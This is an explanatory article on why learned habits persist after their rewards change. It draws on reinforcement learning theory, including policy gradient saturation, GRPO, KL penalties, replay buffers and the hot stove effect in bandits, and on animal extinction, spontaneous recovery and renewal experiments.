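The plain average predicts that relearning will be slower than first learning, the opposite of savings. After 100 rewarded and 234 unrewarded presses, the agent needs another 2,006 rewarded presses to bring its average back to 0.9, a level that a new agent passes on its first rewarded press. Animals often relearn faster than they first learned, so a model of them needs to store something more than either number.

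The figure of twelve presses also depends on the second lever. In a box with no other source of reward, V approaches 0 but never falls below it, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value keeps pressing forever. A small penalty for effort is enough to stop it. If each press subtracts 0.01 from the reward, V approaches −0.01 and drops below 0 after 44 presses. An agent that chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on its estimates, would also press less as V fell, but only until it was pressing about as often as it took any other action.

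People seem to depart from the simple rule in ways that slow extinction. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) describes a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises and a choice trace, a quantity that rises every time the agent takes an action, whatever the outcome. The paper cites a meta-analysis that found signs of both features in nine sets of human data.

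If the learning rate for bad surprises is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the agent takes 24 presses to switch levers. The choice trace works like a bonus for familiarity, much as in Thorndike's law of exercise. If a full trace is worth as much as a reward of 0.2, V has to fall below 0.1 before the agent prefers the second lever, which takes 22 presses at the original learning rate. If the trace is worth more than 0.3, unrewarded presses alone never end the agent's preference for the first lever. The agent first has to pick the second lever by chance often enough for the trace to fade.

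A bias toward good surprises can be useful. Hoxha and colleagues let populations of 1,000 simulated agents evolve over 200 generations, and agents that learned faster from good surprises than from bad ones took over in nearly every environment with stable rewards. The exception was the environment with the most generous rewards, where failures were rarer and so more informative. The choice trace evolved much less reliably.

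### Learning preferences instead of values

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly and use value estimates, if at all, only as an aid. Developers use them for much of the reward-based training of language models.

With two actions, a single number θ can describe the whole policy. It is the log-odds of the habitual action, the natural logarithm of π/(1 − π), where π is the probability of that action. A θ of 0 means the agent is indifferent, 2.2 means it takes the habitual action 90% of the time, and 6.9 means 99.9%. The algorithm nudges θ in whichever direction raises the expected reward. If the habitual action pays d more than the other, the expected update is

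change in θ = η × π(1 − π) × d

where η is the step size. The factor π(1 − π) appears because it is the rate at which π changes with θ. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the formula for any number of actions. Each action's preference changes in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward.

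The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the agent is indifferent (π = 0.5), 0.09 when π is 0.9, and about 0.001 when π is 0.999. Researchers call a policy saturated when it is so close to certainty that it barely changes.

Now suppose the rewards reverse, so that the habitual action pays 0 and the other pays 1. The difference is 1 in size, and the step size is 0.1. To find how long the agent takes to become indifferent, one can treat the updates as a continuous flow and add up the time that each small change in θ takes. Since 1/(π(1 − π)) equals 2 + 2 cosh θ, the total is

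updates to indifference = (2 sinh θ + 2θ) / (step size × difference)

From π = 0.9 this comes to about 133 updates. From 0.99 it is about 1,080, and from 0.999 about 10,100. For a strong habit, each further nine in the probability multiplies the time by roughly ten. (If the agent stores a separate preference for each action, as in the formula of Mei and colleagues, both preferences move and all these times halve.)

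The agent's behaviour barely changes for most of the 10,100 updates, so someone watching could easily conclude that the agent had stopped learning. Halfway through, it still takes the habitual action 99.8% of the time. It needs nearly 10,000 updates to get from 99.9% down to 90%, and only 133 more to reach 50%.

Training follows the same formula in the other direction. An agent that starts indifferent takes about 10,100 updates to reach 99.9%, so the reversal takes as long as the training did. Unlike V, θ depends strongly on how long training lasted. The agent still shows no savings when retrained, because at θ = 0 it is identical to a novice. That argument doesn't apply to a neural network, because many different weight settings can produce the same probabilities.

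The formula gives the average update, but an agent learns only from the actions it takes. An agent that chooses the habitual action 99.9% of the time tries the other about once in a thousand choices. If its running average of rewards is up to date, nearly all the learning happens on those rare tries, each of which moves θ by about 0.1. The time an agent takes to become indifferent between the two actions can therefore vary a good deal between runs.

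Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, tested a more extreme case. Their agent chose among three actions and began by taking a worthless one about 99.99% of the time, while another action gave a reward of 1. Neither the standard method nor a version that used the exact average update learned anything in 1,000 steps. They also show that when the agent is almost certain to choose one action, both the average update and the random variation in the updates vanish, so the agent is unlikely to change its habit even by chance. Their proposed fix lets noise in the reward shift the agent's preferences until it tries another action.

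Having several alternatives can also slow the change. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts by taking the worst action 94% of the time. If it initially takes the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, it gets close to the best policy within 100 updates. If those two percentages are swapped, it first moves to the second-best action and then needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it. This fairly good habit is harder to give up than the bad one because the best action's reward is only slightly higher. Mei and colleagues also prove that an agent with exact gradients always finds the best policy eventually, so saturation delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

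*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) attributes the slow response to the update being multiplied by the action's probability. The paper compares policy gradients with Hedge, an older algorithm without this factor. Under Hedge, θ would change by the step size times the difference on every round, so an agent at 99.9% would become indifferent after 69 updates rather than 10,100.

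This comparison makes Hedge look better than it is, because under Hedge θ also grows steadily throughout training. With two actions and equally long training, both methods take the same time to return to indifference. This fits the simulations of Hennes and colleagues, in which an agent played a matching game against an opponent that chose heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. With two actions, the policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew only as roughly the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always lost, the policy gradient's shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. But Hedge needs to know the reward every action would have given, which an animal pressing one lever can't see.

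### When every action earns the same

A reversal makes another action better, but removing a reward may not. If pressing and not pressing both give a reward of 0, the difference between them, d, is 0, and so is the expected update, whatever the value of π. The probability of pressing therefore stays at 99.9% indefinitely. Thorndike's revised theory made much the same prediction.

The shortfall in reward does little to weaken the habit. Each empty press yields less reward than the agent's running average, which lowers θ slightly. But the other action also yields less than the average, and each try of it raises θ by a much larger amount. Because the agent tries it so rarely, the two effects cancel exactly on average. Even if the agent never tries the other action, θ drops by only about 0.001 before the running average reaches zero, assuming the average falls by a tenth with each press.

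A small penalty for pressing has less effect here than it has on V. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, an agent that presses 99.9% of the time needs about a million updates to become indifferent, whereas the agent that estimates values stops after 44 presses.

Garg and colleagues prove, slightly more generally, that the expected update is also zero if all the actions the agent ever takes give the same reward, even if one it never takes would give more. Agents that estimate values have a related problem, because their estimate for an option doesn't change if they never retry it.

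Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has the model answer the same prompt several times. It scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer earns the same reward, every score is zero. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward then has no effect on the model.

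Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, their standard deviation also sets the size of the update. If k of the G answers in a group are right, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times the contrast between the right and wrong answers. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when they are all right or all wrong.

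When a developer stops rewarding a behaviour, a group of answers can produce no update even if the answers vary a lot, because they all now earn the same reward. The same can happen when a developer starts penalising the behaviour, if the habit is so strong that every answer in the group contains it. Bay and Yearick give the chance of a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability of a right answer and G is the number of answers in the group. For a model that shows the unwanted behaviour 99.9% of the time and gives eight answers per prompt, about 99.2% of groups produce no update. At 90%, the figure is 43%. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the rare exceptions, which makes the expected update at 99.9% about 2.6 times that of the plain policy gradient, though still very small.

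Something like this may have happened in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). GRPO learned nothing from 30 safety prompts and began to learn only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. If a prompt always draws unsafe answers, GRPO has no safer ones to compare them with. The researchers did not report how many groups were unanimous, so this explanation is plausible but unchecked.

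*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for unanimous groups, in which every sampled answer earns the same reward. DAPO detects these groups and samples again. This makes training more efficient, but it can't help with a prompt on which every possible answer earns the same reward. RL-ZVP scores answers by how uncertain the model was as it wrote them, so a unanimous group can still change the model.

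### Penalties and bonuses that pull the policy back

Even with no reward signal, the model may still change. Developers often include a penalty for departing from a reference model, such as the model as it was before the reward training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty:

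π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y, and R(y) is the reward for that answer. If every answer earns the same reward, the exponential multiplies every probability by the same amount. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 cancels this, so the best policy is the reference model itself. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same formula and shows that maximising the penalised reward amounts to moving the policy as close as possible to the distribution the formula gives.

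With two actions, the formula sets the best log-odds at the reference model's log-odds plus d/β. Suppose the reference model takes an action 10% of the time, a log-odds of about −2.2. If the action's reward is now 1 higher than the alternative's and β is 0.2, training raises the log-odds by 5 to about 2.8, or 94%, where the penalty's pull exactly balances the reward's. If the developer then removes the reward but keeps the penalty, the penalty at first pulls the model back as strongly as the reward had pulled it away. With a step size of 0.1, the action's probability falls to 50% after about 290 updates and continues towards 10%. If the developer removed the penalty too, the probability would stay at 94%.

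The pull contains the same factor π(1 − π), so a saturated policy also returns slowly. The prediction also holds only if the developer keeps training on prompts where the behaviour appears and the reference model lacks the habit. If the developer has replaced the reference with a newer model that already has the habit, the penalty helps preserve the habit.

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for spreading its choices. It is equivalent to a penalty for departing from a policy that takes every action equally often, so it moves the agent back towards even odds after a reward disappears. It also limits how strong the habit can become. Mei and colleagues show that with two actions, the optimal log-odds of choosing the better one are d/τ, where d is the difference in reward and τ sets the size of the bonus. With d = 1 and τ = 0.2, the probability of choosing the better action levels off at 99.3%,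 however long the training lasts. If the rewards then reverse, the agent takes about 900 updates to become indifferent, compared with about 1,600 from the same point without the bonus. The drawback is that before the reversal, the agent keeps taking the worse action about 0.7% of the time for as long as the bonus stays.

Mei and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus speeds up learning when the agent has exact gradients and a separate preference for each action in each situation, but real agents usually have neither. When Garg and colleagues swapped the left and right actions halfway through two simulated control tasks, adding the bonus did not seem to help the standard method.

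### Using news about the outcome

After devaluation, whether an agent can use the bad news about pellets before it next presses the lever depends on what it has stored.

A model-free agent stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each action it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the situation it ends up in, V(s′) is the reward it expects from there on, and γ is a discount on later rewards. News about pellets can enter this formula only if the agent acts and gets a result. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, argue that this is more than a quirk of the algorithm. The stored value lumps all the expected future rewards into one number, with no record of how much each outcome contributed. Even if the agent could somehow register that pellets were now worthless, it would not know how much to subtract.

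A model-based agent works the value out when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

P is the probability that the action leads to s′, R is the reward there, and the sum covers every possible result. Suppose each lever press brings a pellet worth 1, and sickness then lowers the pellet's value to −0.5. The model-based agent changes one entry in R and immediately values the press at −0.5. The model-free agent still values it at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, it must press the lever and receive a pellet 11 times before its estimate falls below 0.

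The usual devaluation test delivers no pellets, so the model-free agent's estimate of the value of pressing falls during the test. It falls in the same way whether or not the pellets had made the agent sick. If pressing is a habit, the theory therefore predicts that agents that got sick and agents that did not will press equally often at each stage of the test, though both groups can slow down.

The model-based prediction assumes that the agent knows the press leads to pellets, has learned that pellets are bad, and recalculates values in the right places. The last assumption can easily fail. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a grid with two goals that gave rewards of 4 and 2. They then reduced the larger reward to 1 and let the agents experience only the area around that goal. An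 agent that kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen squares learned to head for the other goal from everywhere else on the grid, but one that recalculated only the value of its current square did not. Another agent failed because its model predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that it would keep following its old route.

Animals may use both methods. Drummond and Niv describe a proposal by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that the brain relies, for each decision, on whichever system gives the more certain estimate. The model-free system's estimates become more certain with practice, while the model-based system's estimates become less certain the further ahead they extend. On this theory, long training can make an animal insensitive to devaluation without making the stored value decay more slowly.

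### Training on old experience

Many agents keep past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. This lets them learn more from each experience, but it can greatly prolong a habit. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 presses that each earned a reward of 1, and the agent keeps pressing after the rewards stop. It trains on a mixture of old and new presses, so V settles near the average reward in the buffer. If the buffer keeps everything, V falls below 0.3 only after about 233,000 unrewarded presses, just as with a plain average. If the buffer has room for only 100,000 presses and discards the oldest first, V falls below 0.3 after a little over 70,000.

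In this situation a higher learning rate hardly helps, because the agent only learns the average of out-of-date data faster. The figures apply if the agent samples all its experiences equally often and trains enough for V to keep up with changes in the buffer. An agent that sampled recent experiences more often would change sooner.

Old data can also distort a learned model of the environment. Wan and colleagues found that old data kept agents' estimates of a reduced reward too high. Emptying the buffer removes this data, but someone has to know that the reward has changed. Emptying it may also cause an agent that uses a neural network to forget what it had learned about places it no longer visits.

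## Why an avoided option can keep its bad estimate

A learner usually has to choose an option to find out how rewarding it is. If it overrates an option, it chooses that option again, gets a disappointing result and lowers its estimate. But when it underrates an option, it chooses something else, so its estimate stays too low.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* traces the name to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of restaurants. Someone who has a bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back, but someone who happens to have a good meal at a bad one will return and discover that it is bad.

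Denrell and March studied options that look bad at first because of bad luck, but a reward change can produce the same errors without bad luck. A learner who keeps choosing an option that has turned bad gets evidence that the old estimate is too high, while one who avoids an option that has turned good gets no evidence that the estimate is too low. An aversion can therefore outlast its cause indefinitely, as it may have done for Watson's child and the radiator. A rewarded habit can also last a long time, but the learner keeps experiencing the new conditions.

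A mediocre first impression is enough to produce this effect, even without pain. For example, a diner who was unimpressed by the other dishes at a restaurant always orders the one good dish and doesn't try the others again.

### Two options and one bad experience

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5. A learner with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with an estimate of 0 for option B, tries it once, and receives −10, which lowers the estimate to −5. From then on, B always gives a reward of 1.

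A greedy learner always takes the option with the highest estimate, so it never chooses B again and loses 0.5 on every trial.

The learner would prefer B to A after trying B four times, because its estimate of B would rise to −2, −0.5, 0.25 and then 0.625, which is above A's 0.5. A learner that picks at random on 10% of trials picks B on half of those, or one trial in twenty, so it would need about 80 trials to try B four times. If it kept a plain average of B's payoffs instead, it would need 22 tries, or about 440 trials.

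A softmax learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/temperature), so it rarely picks options that look much worse than the others. At a temperature of 1, its chance of picking B is 1/(1 + e^5.5), or about 1 in 246, so it takes about 246 trials on average to retry B. The second retry takes only about 13 more trials, the third about 4 and the fourth about 2.

The severity of the bad experience matters much more for softmax than for random picking. If B had once given a reward of −20, its estimate would be −10. The random picker would need five tries of B instead of four, which would take about 100 trials. The softmax learner would go about 36,000 trials before trying B once.

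In the reverse case, B once paid 12, which left its estimate at 6, and it now pays nothing. The estimate is again wrong by 6, and B is now worse than A by as much as it was better in the earlier example. The greedy learner takes B four times in a row, lowering its estimate to 3, 1.5, 0.75 and then 0.375, and switches to A. The overestimate lasts four trials, whereas an underestimate of the same size lasts forever.

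Less dramatic bad luck can also trap a greedy learner. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a standard example with two options that pay either 0 or 1. The learner tries each once, and the better option happens to pay 0 while the worse one pays 1. The worse option's average can fall but never reaches 0, the better option's average, so the learner never goes back. Greedy learners typically have some chance of failing permanently in problems of this kind, called bandit problems.

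Language models can behave similarly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents delegated work to one of two peers over 50 rounds. Across 30 runs, they tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, and that peer was sometimes the worse one. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), training language models on bandit problems reduced their overall losses but made them more likely to abandon the best option permanently. Neither experiment changed the rewards midway, but an agent that has stopped trying an option would have no way to notice such a change.

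### Choosing an option less often is enough

In the examples so far, the learner avoids B entirely or almost entirely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that choosing an option less often after a poor experience also produces a bias. For example, an employer who has had a poor experience with graduates of one university might still hire from it, but less often.

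In Denrell's simplest model, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner draws k payoffs and averages them. If the average is above a threshold c, the learner draws h more, and otherwise it draws l more. It then averages everything it has seen. The expected value of this final average is

E = −[σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))] × exp(−c²k/2σ²)

The true mean is 0, so E is also the bias. It is negative whenever h is larger than l, and its magnitude grows with the difference between them.

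In Denrell's main example, the learner draws twice, then draws ten more times if the average is positive and once more if it is negative. With σ = 1 and c = 0, the mean bias is −0.141, and 58.7% of the final averages are too low (an exact calculation gives 58.5%). This bias arises even though the learner correctly averages the draws it sees.

The bias arises because a learner draws fewer payoffs after a bad start than after a good one, so the bad start is averaged with less new evidence. If a learner's first two draws average +1 and it then draws ten more, its expected final average is 1/6. If the first two average −1 and it draws only one more, its expected final average is −2/3, which is four times as far from zero.

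Denrell proves that the average is biased downwards for any payoff distribution with a finite mean, if a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. The same holds for a learner with a fixed learning rate, which gives recent payoffs more weight. If the distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, most learners end up with an average that is too low. The bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling, so avoiding an option delays the correction of a bad estimate but prevents it only if the avoidance is complete.

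*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for common bandit algorithms over many rounds. Suppose each of two options gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A learner tries both once and then takes whichever did better, with ties going to the first. After three draws, the expected average reward from each option is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. In simulations of 500 rounds, greedy choice left even the best option's average too low. An algorithm that favoured less-tried options soon removed the best option's bias.

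Avoiding options with bad estimates can make an algorithm look cautious even though nobody designed it to be. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) considers a choice between a certain 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1. The learner usually takes the option with the better average so far but sometimes picks at random, at a rate that shrinks towards zero slowly enough that it never stops exploring. Although the two options are worth the same, the probability that the learner takes the certain 0 approaches 100%. This happens because the learner often chooses the risky option while its average is above 0, which soon changes the average, but rarely chooses it once the average is below 0, so a low average persists. In one simulation, the learner favoured the safe option for a long time even though the risky one was worth 0.1 more.

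### Better reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem

Denrell uses Bayesian learners to test whether a learner escapes the bias if it takes account of how little it knows about an option. These learners start with a correct prior, which is the distribution from which the option's true value is drawn, and update it by the rules of probability.

On average, these learners have no bias. If the mean of the prior is 0, their final beliefs also average 0, even when those with a favourable first impression sample more. This is because a Bayesian learner's estimate already takes into account what further evidence is expected to show, so that evidence does not change it on average.

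Most learners nevertheless end up with a belief below 0. Denrell repeated the earlier sampling scheme with true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The share of learners who finished with a negative belief was 53.4% when the noise in each payoff had a variance of 1 and 57.7% when it had a variance of 5. Learners with a bad first impression collect little further evidence, so their beliefs stay negative but moderate. Learners with a good first impression collect more and can become confident that the option is very good. In the average, a smaller number of strongly positive beliefs therefore balances a larger number of mildly negative ones.

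Most people in a group can therefore underrate something even if each of them has reasoned well from what they have seen.

Denrell's Bayesian learners face an option whose true value is fixed. *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions* (Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues, 2015) models a learner that knows conditions can change. At each step the learner either rests, which yields 0, or tries, which yields 1 on success and −1 on failure. Trying succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones. Conditions switch with a probability of either 40% or 1% per step, and the learner has to infer which probability applies. The researchers calculated the strategy that yields the most in the long run.

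Even under this strategy, about 9% of individuals were resting when conditions were good and unlikely to change soon. *Depression and anxiety* explains that some had failed by chance and stopped trying, so they did not discover that they had been unlucky. Others had rightly stopped while conditions were bad and had not yet checked again.

A long run of success could make the avoidance last longer. After 20 successes in a row, a learner reasonably concludes that conditions rarely change. If it then fails a few times, it infers that conditions have turned bad and will stay bad, so it waits a long time before trying again. After only five successes, it would infer from the same failures that conditions change more often, and it would try again sooner. This result assumes that good and bad conditions last equally long on average. If bad spells were usually short, a history of success would be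 a reason to keep trying.

### Ways to bring a learner back

Random exploration guarantees that the learner eventually returns to an avoided option, but it can lose a lot of reward. In the example with A and B, while B still gives −10, a learner that picks at random on 10% of trials averages −0.025 per trial, compared with 0.5 for one that avoids B. Once B gives 1 and the exploring learner has found out, it averages 0.975 per trial, while the avoiding learner still averages 0.5. Even ignoring the trials it takes to notice each change, exploring at this rate is worthwhile only if B gives 1 at least 52.5% of the time.

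A learner that explores at a constant rate also keeps losing reward to exploration. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that the guaranteed limit on such a learner's total loss grows in proportion to time. Reducing the rate over time gives a much better guarantee if the options never change, but a learner that has almost stopped exploring will be slow to notice a late change.

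More exploration before a change can slow the learner's adjustment afterwards. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) gives an example in which one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 for the first half of the trials and 1 for the second. The learner estimates each option's value by averaging all the rewards it has received from that option. Each time it tries the second option in the first half, it records a 0, which it must later offset with a 1 before that option's average can reach 0.5. Over T trials, the learner's expected loss is at least T/8 at any exploration rate. A learner that never returned to the second option would lose about T/4. A fixed learning rate avoids this problem because old zeros lose their weight.

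A more selective remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms choose the option with the highest value of

estimate + ρ√(ln t / N)

where t is the number of trials so far, N is the number of times the learner has tried that option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. If the learner ignores an option, N stays fixed while ln t rises, so the learner eventually tries it again. Haupt and Narayanan prove that a large enough bonus removes the apparent dislike of risk. Giving more weight to payoffs from choices that the learner was unlikely to make also works, but only with two options and enough exploration.

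How soon the learner in the example retries B depends heavily on the size of the bonus. With ρ = 3 it retries B after about 75 trials, and with ρ = 2 after about 2,600. If B now yields 1, the bonus is by then large enough that the other tries B needs follow immediately. But if ρ is 2 and B still yields −10 on that first retry, the estimate drops to −7.5 and the learner doesn't try B again for about 80 trillion trials.

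Such rare checks make UCB efficient when the options never change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that any method whose losses grow only with the logarithm of time, T, when the options are stable must risk losses of at least about T/log T when they change abruptly, which is nearly proportional to T. If such changes are possible, no method can guarantee losses that grow more slowly than about √T.

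Garivier and Moulines therefore analyse two versions of UCB that reduce the influence of old payoffs. One gives payoffs steadily less weight as they age, and the other uses only the most recent trials. In both, the bonus for trying an avoided option rises as the evidence about it fades. Mendelson and Tadmor show that the second version's worst-case losses over T trials grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), whatever the length of the window. With a short window, the learner keeps having to retest options it has already found to be bad, and with a long one it is slow to respond to a change. Another known algorithm keeps worst-case losses close to √T if there is at most one change. Over a million trials, these rates give losses of roughly 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

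Forgetting doesn't always help on its own. Suppose B's estimate moves 1% of the remaining distance towards 0 on each trial that the learner doesn't choose B. A greedy learner still never returns to B, because 0 is below A's 0.5. The softmax learner returns after about 50 trials instead of 246, but it returns just as soon if B still gives −10.

Denrell and March argue more generally that slower, less precise or less reliably remembered learning reduces the bias against options that did badly at first. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the original −10 lowers B's estimate only to −1, and the softmax learner first retries B after five or six trials. But such a learner also takes longer to abandon options that really are bad.

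Information about options not taken addresses the problem more directly. If the greedy learner saw the reward B would have given on each trial, it would switch to B after four trials without taking any risk. Denrell's earlier *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) predicts that people who get such information will take more risks. The information may not fully remove the asymmetry in people, however. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) found that participants adapted more slowly to a risky option that improved than to one that got worse, even when they saw both outcomes. Free choice also does not always preserve a bias in people. *The road not taken* found only weak support for lasting bias, and participants' lopsided choices evened out over time.

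Other people can also bring someone back to an avoided option. Denrell's research page, *Hot Stove Effect*, gives examples of friends who invite a person to join an activity and bosses who assign it. This resembles forced exploration, except that someone else chooses when it happens.

However, expecting to be forced to try an option can make a learner try it less often by choice. When Trimmer and colleagues added a chance of forced attempts, this became the best strategy because the learner could expect to get the information anyway. When it expected no forced attempts, it waited at most 13 steps between tries after repeated failures. When it expected a 50% chance of a forced attempt at each step but none came, the longest wait rose to 44 steps.

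### When to stay away

Whether B is worth trying again depends on how much the learner could gain or lose, as with the short cut past the vicious dog. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B now gives a reward of 1 and a 90% chance that it still gives −10, and one try will show which is true. Compared with choosing the other option, trying B gains 0.5 on this and every later trial if B has improved, and loses 10.5 once if it has not. Trying B is therefore worthwhile only if the learner expects to make at least 190 choices. If the chance of improvement is 50%, 22 choices are enough.

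If the bad outcome were −1,000, the 10% chance would justify a look only for a learner with about 18,000 choices ahead of it.

Trimmer and colleagues relate their model to Randolph Nesse's "smoke-detector principle". When a needless defence does little harm but a missing one could be disastrous, the best setting produces many false alarms. If an option could kill the learner, no number of future choices can make up for that outcome, because the learner would not live to make them. The learner then needs a safer source of evidence, such as watching someone else or testing the option from a distance.

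## Experiments that stop rewarding a learned response

When an experimenter stops delivering pellets but leaves the lever in place, a rat can discover the change by continuing to press. Within a few sessions, it almost stops pressing. But a few days' rest or a move to another box can make it start again, even though pressing still produces no pellets.

### How responding declines

In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (2011), Bouton, Todd and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets in daily half-hour sessions. A pellet became available at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds, and the next press delivered it, so many presses earned nothing. After five sessions the researchers stopped the pellets, and the rats pressed less and less over the next four sessions.

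Pigeons can stop making a learned response within a single session once it no longer earns food. Peschken and colleagues' birds took about 22 trials to learn which of two new pictures brought food, and about 26 to meet the criterion for extinction after the food stopped. These trials were mixed with others that showed a familiar pair of pictures, where correct choices still earned food. The birds kept choosing correctly between the familiar pictures, so they had not stopped responding to the new ones just because they were tired or full.

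When the reward stops, responding may rise briefly before it declines, an effect called the extinction burst. It also becomes more varied. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, gave six rats a row of five levers, but only the middle one produced condensed milk. When the milk stopped, the rats pressed far less but spread their remaining presses more widely over the levers. Russell's hungry monkey similarly tries new things once its old method fails.

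### Recovery after a rest

*Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* credits the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov with the first report of spontaneous recovery. One of his dogs stopped salivating at a signal that no longer predicted food, but after a delay it salivated at the signal again.

People can also resume a learned response after it has stopped working. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which students clicked a mouse to destroy enemy vehicles in a video game. The students clicked more than 100 times a minute while this worked and fewer than 20 times a minute once it had stopped working. Two days later, they clicked more than 40 times a minute, even though clicking still didn't work.

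A lost fear can return more strongly after a longer rest. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) describes an experiment by Gregory Quirk in which rats lost their fear of a signal for shock, then waited in their home cages for up to 14 days. The longer they waited, the more fear they showed when they met the signal again. If they had only been forgetting that the signal predicted shock, longer waits would have reduced their fear.

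### Recovery in a different place

Bouton and colleagues tested renewal with two kinds of box. One had striped walls and smelled of pine cleaner, while the other had plain walls, a different floor and smelled of lemon. Half the rats went through extinction in the box where they had learned to press a lever, and half in the other box. Every rat then spent ten minutes in each box, where pressing the lever delivered nothing.

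Rats that had learned to press in one box and stopped in another pressed over ten times as much when they returned to the first, an effect called ABA renewal. Rats in the AAB group, which had learned and stopped in the same box, pressed 67% more in a different one. All 32 rats pressed more outside the box where they had gone through extinction. In a further experiment with separate boxes for training, extinction and testing (ABC), 15 of 16 rats pressed more outside the extinction box.

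In the AAB and ABC tests, rats resumed pressing in a place where it had never been rewarded, so leaving the place where pressing had been extinguished was enough to bring it back. Rats that had 12 extinction sessions instead of four pressed less overall, but their AAB renewal was no weaker.

However, AAB renewal is less dependable than it appears from these numbers. Several earlier experiments had failed to find it. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats learned to check a port at a signal for a drink. After extinction, they responded less in a new setting than in the old one. Bouton and colleagues' rats had eaten free pellets in both boxes before their lever training, so the second box was not entirely neutral.

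The strength of ABA renewal does not seem to depend on rats associating the training box with food. Bouton and colleagues put some rats back in that box four times for every extinction session, with the lever withdrawn and no pellets. This should have weakened the association, but renewal was just as strong. The rats may instead have learned that pressing works in that box, which they can't unlearn without a lever to press.

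Renewal can restore the form of a habit as well as its rate. When Benavides and colleagues returned their rats to the training box, five of the six pressed more on the first day than at the end of extinction, and five pressed the middle lever most. In all six, the ranking of the levers by number of presses was closer to the ranking at the end of training than to the one at the end of extinction. In a second experiment, in which pressing any lever could produce a reward, each of another six rats had developed its own preferences, and five went back to their favourite lever. The samples were small, and there was no comparison group that stayed in the extinction box.

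A seemingly minor feature of a place can affect the return of a learned response more than the wider surroundings do. Peschken and colleagues changed both a pigeon's position in a large arena, marked by coloured light and a big landmark, and the background colour of a small touchscreen. They then restored only one of the two. Restoring the screen colour produced about 14 renewed responses on average, and restoring the position produced about 7.

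In a second version, the changed colour appeared on the screen that started each trial but not while the bird was choosing between the pictures. Restoring the original colour then produced almost no renewal. Peschken and colleagues conclude that animals learn which stimuli count as context, partly from how closely those stimuli coincide with the choice and its result. Every bird did this version second, and renewal shrank with repetition, so practice may explain part of the drop.

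Extinguished avoidance can renew too, as *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* reports for rats.

### Recovery when an outcome returns or an alternative fails

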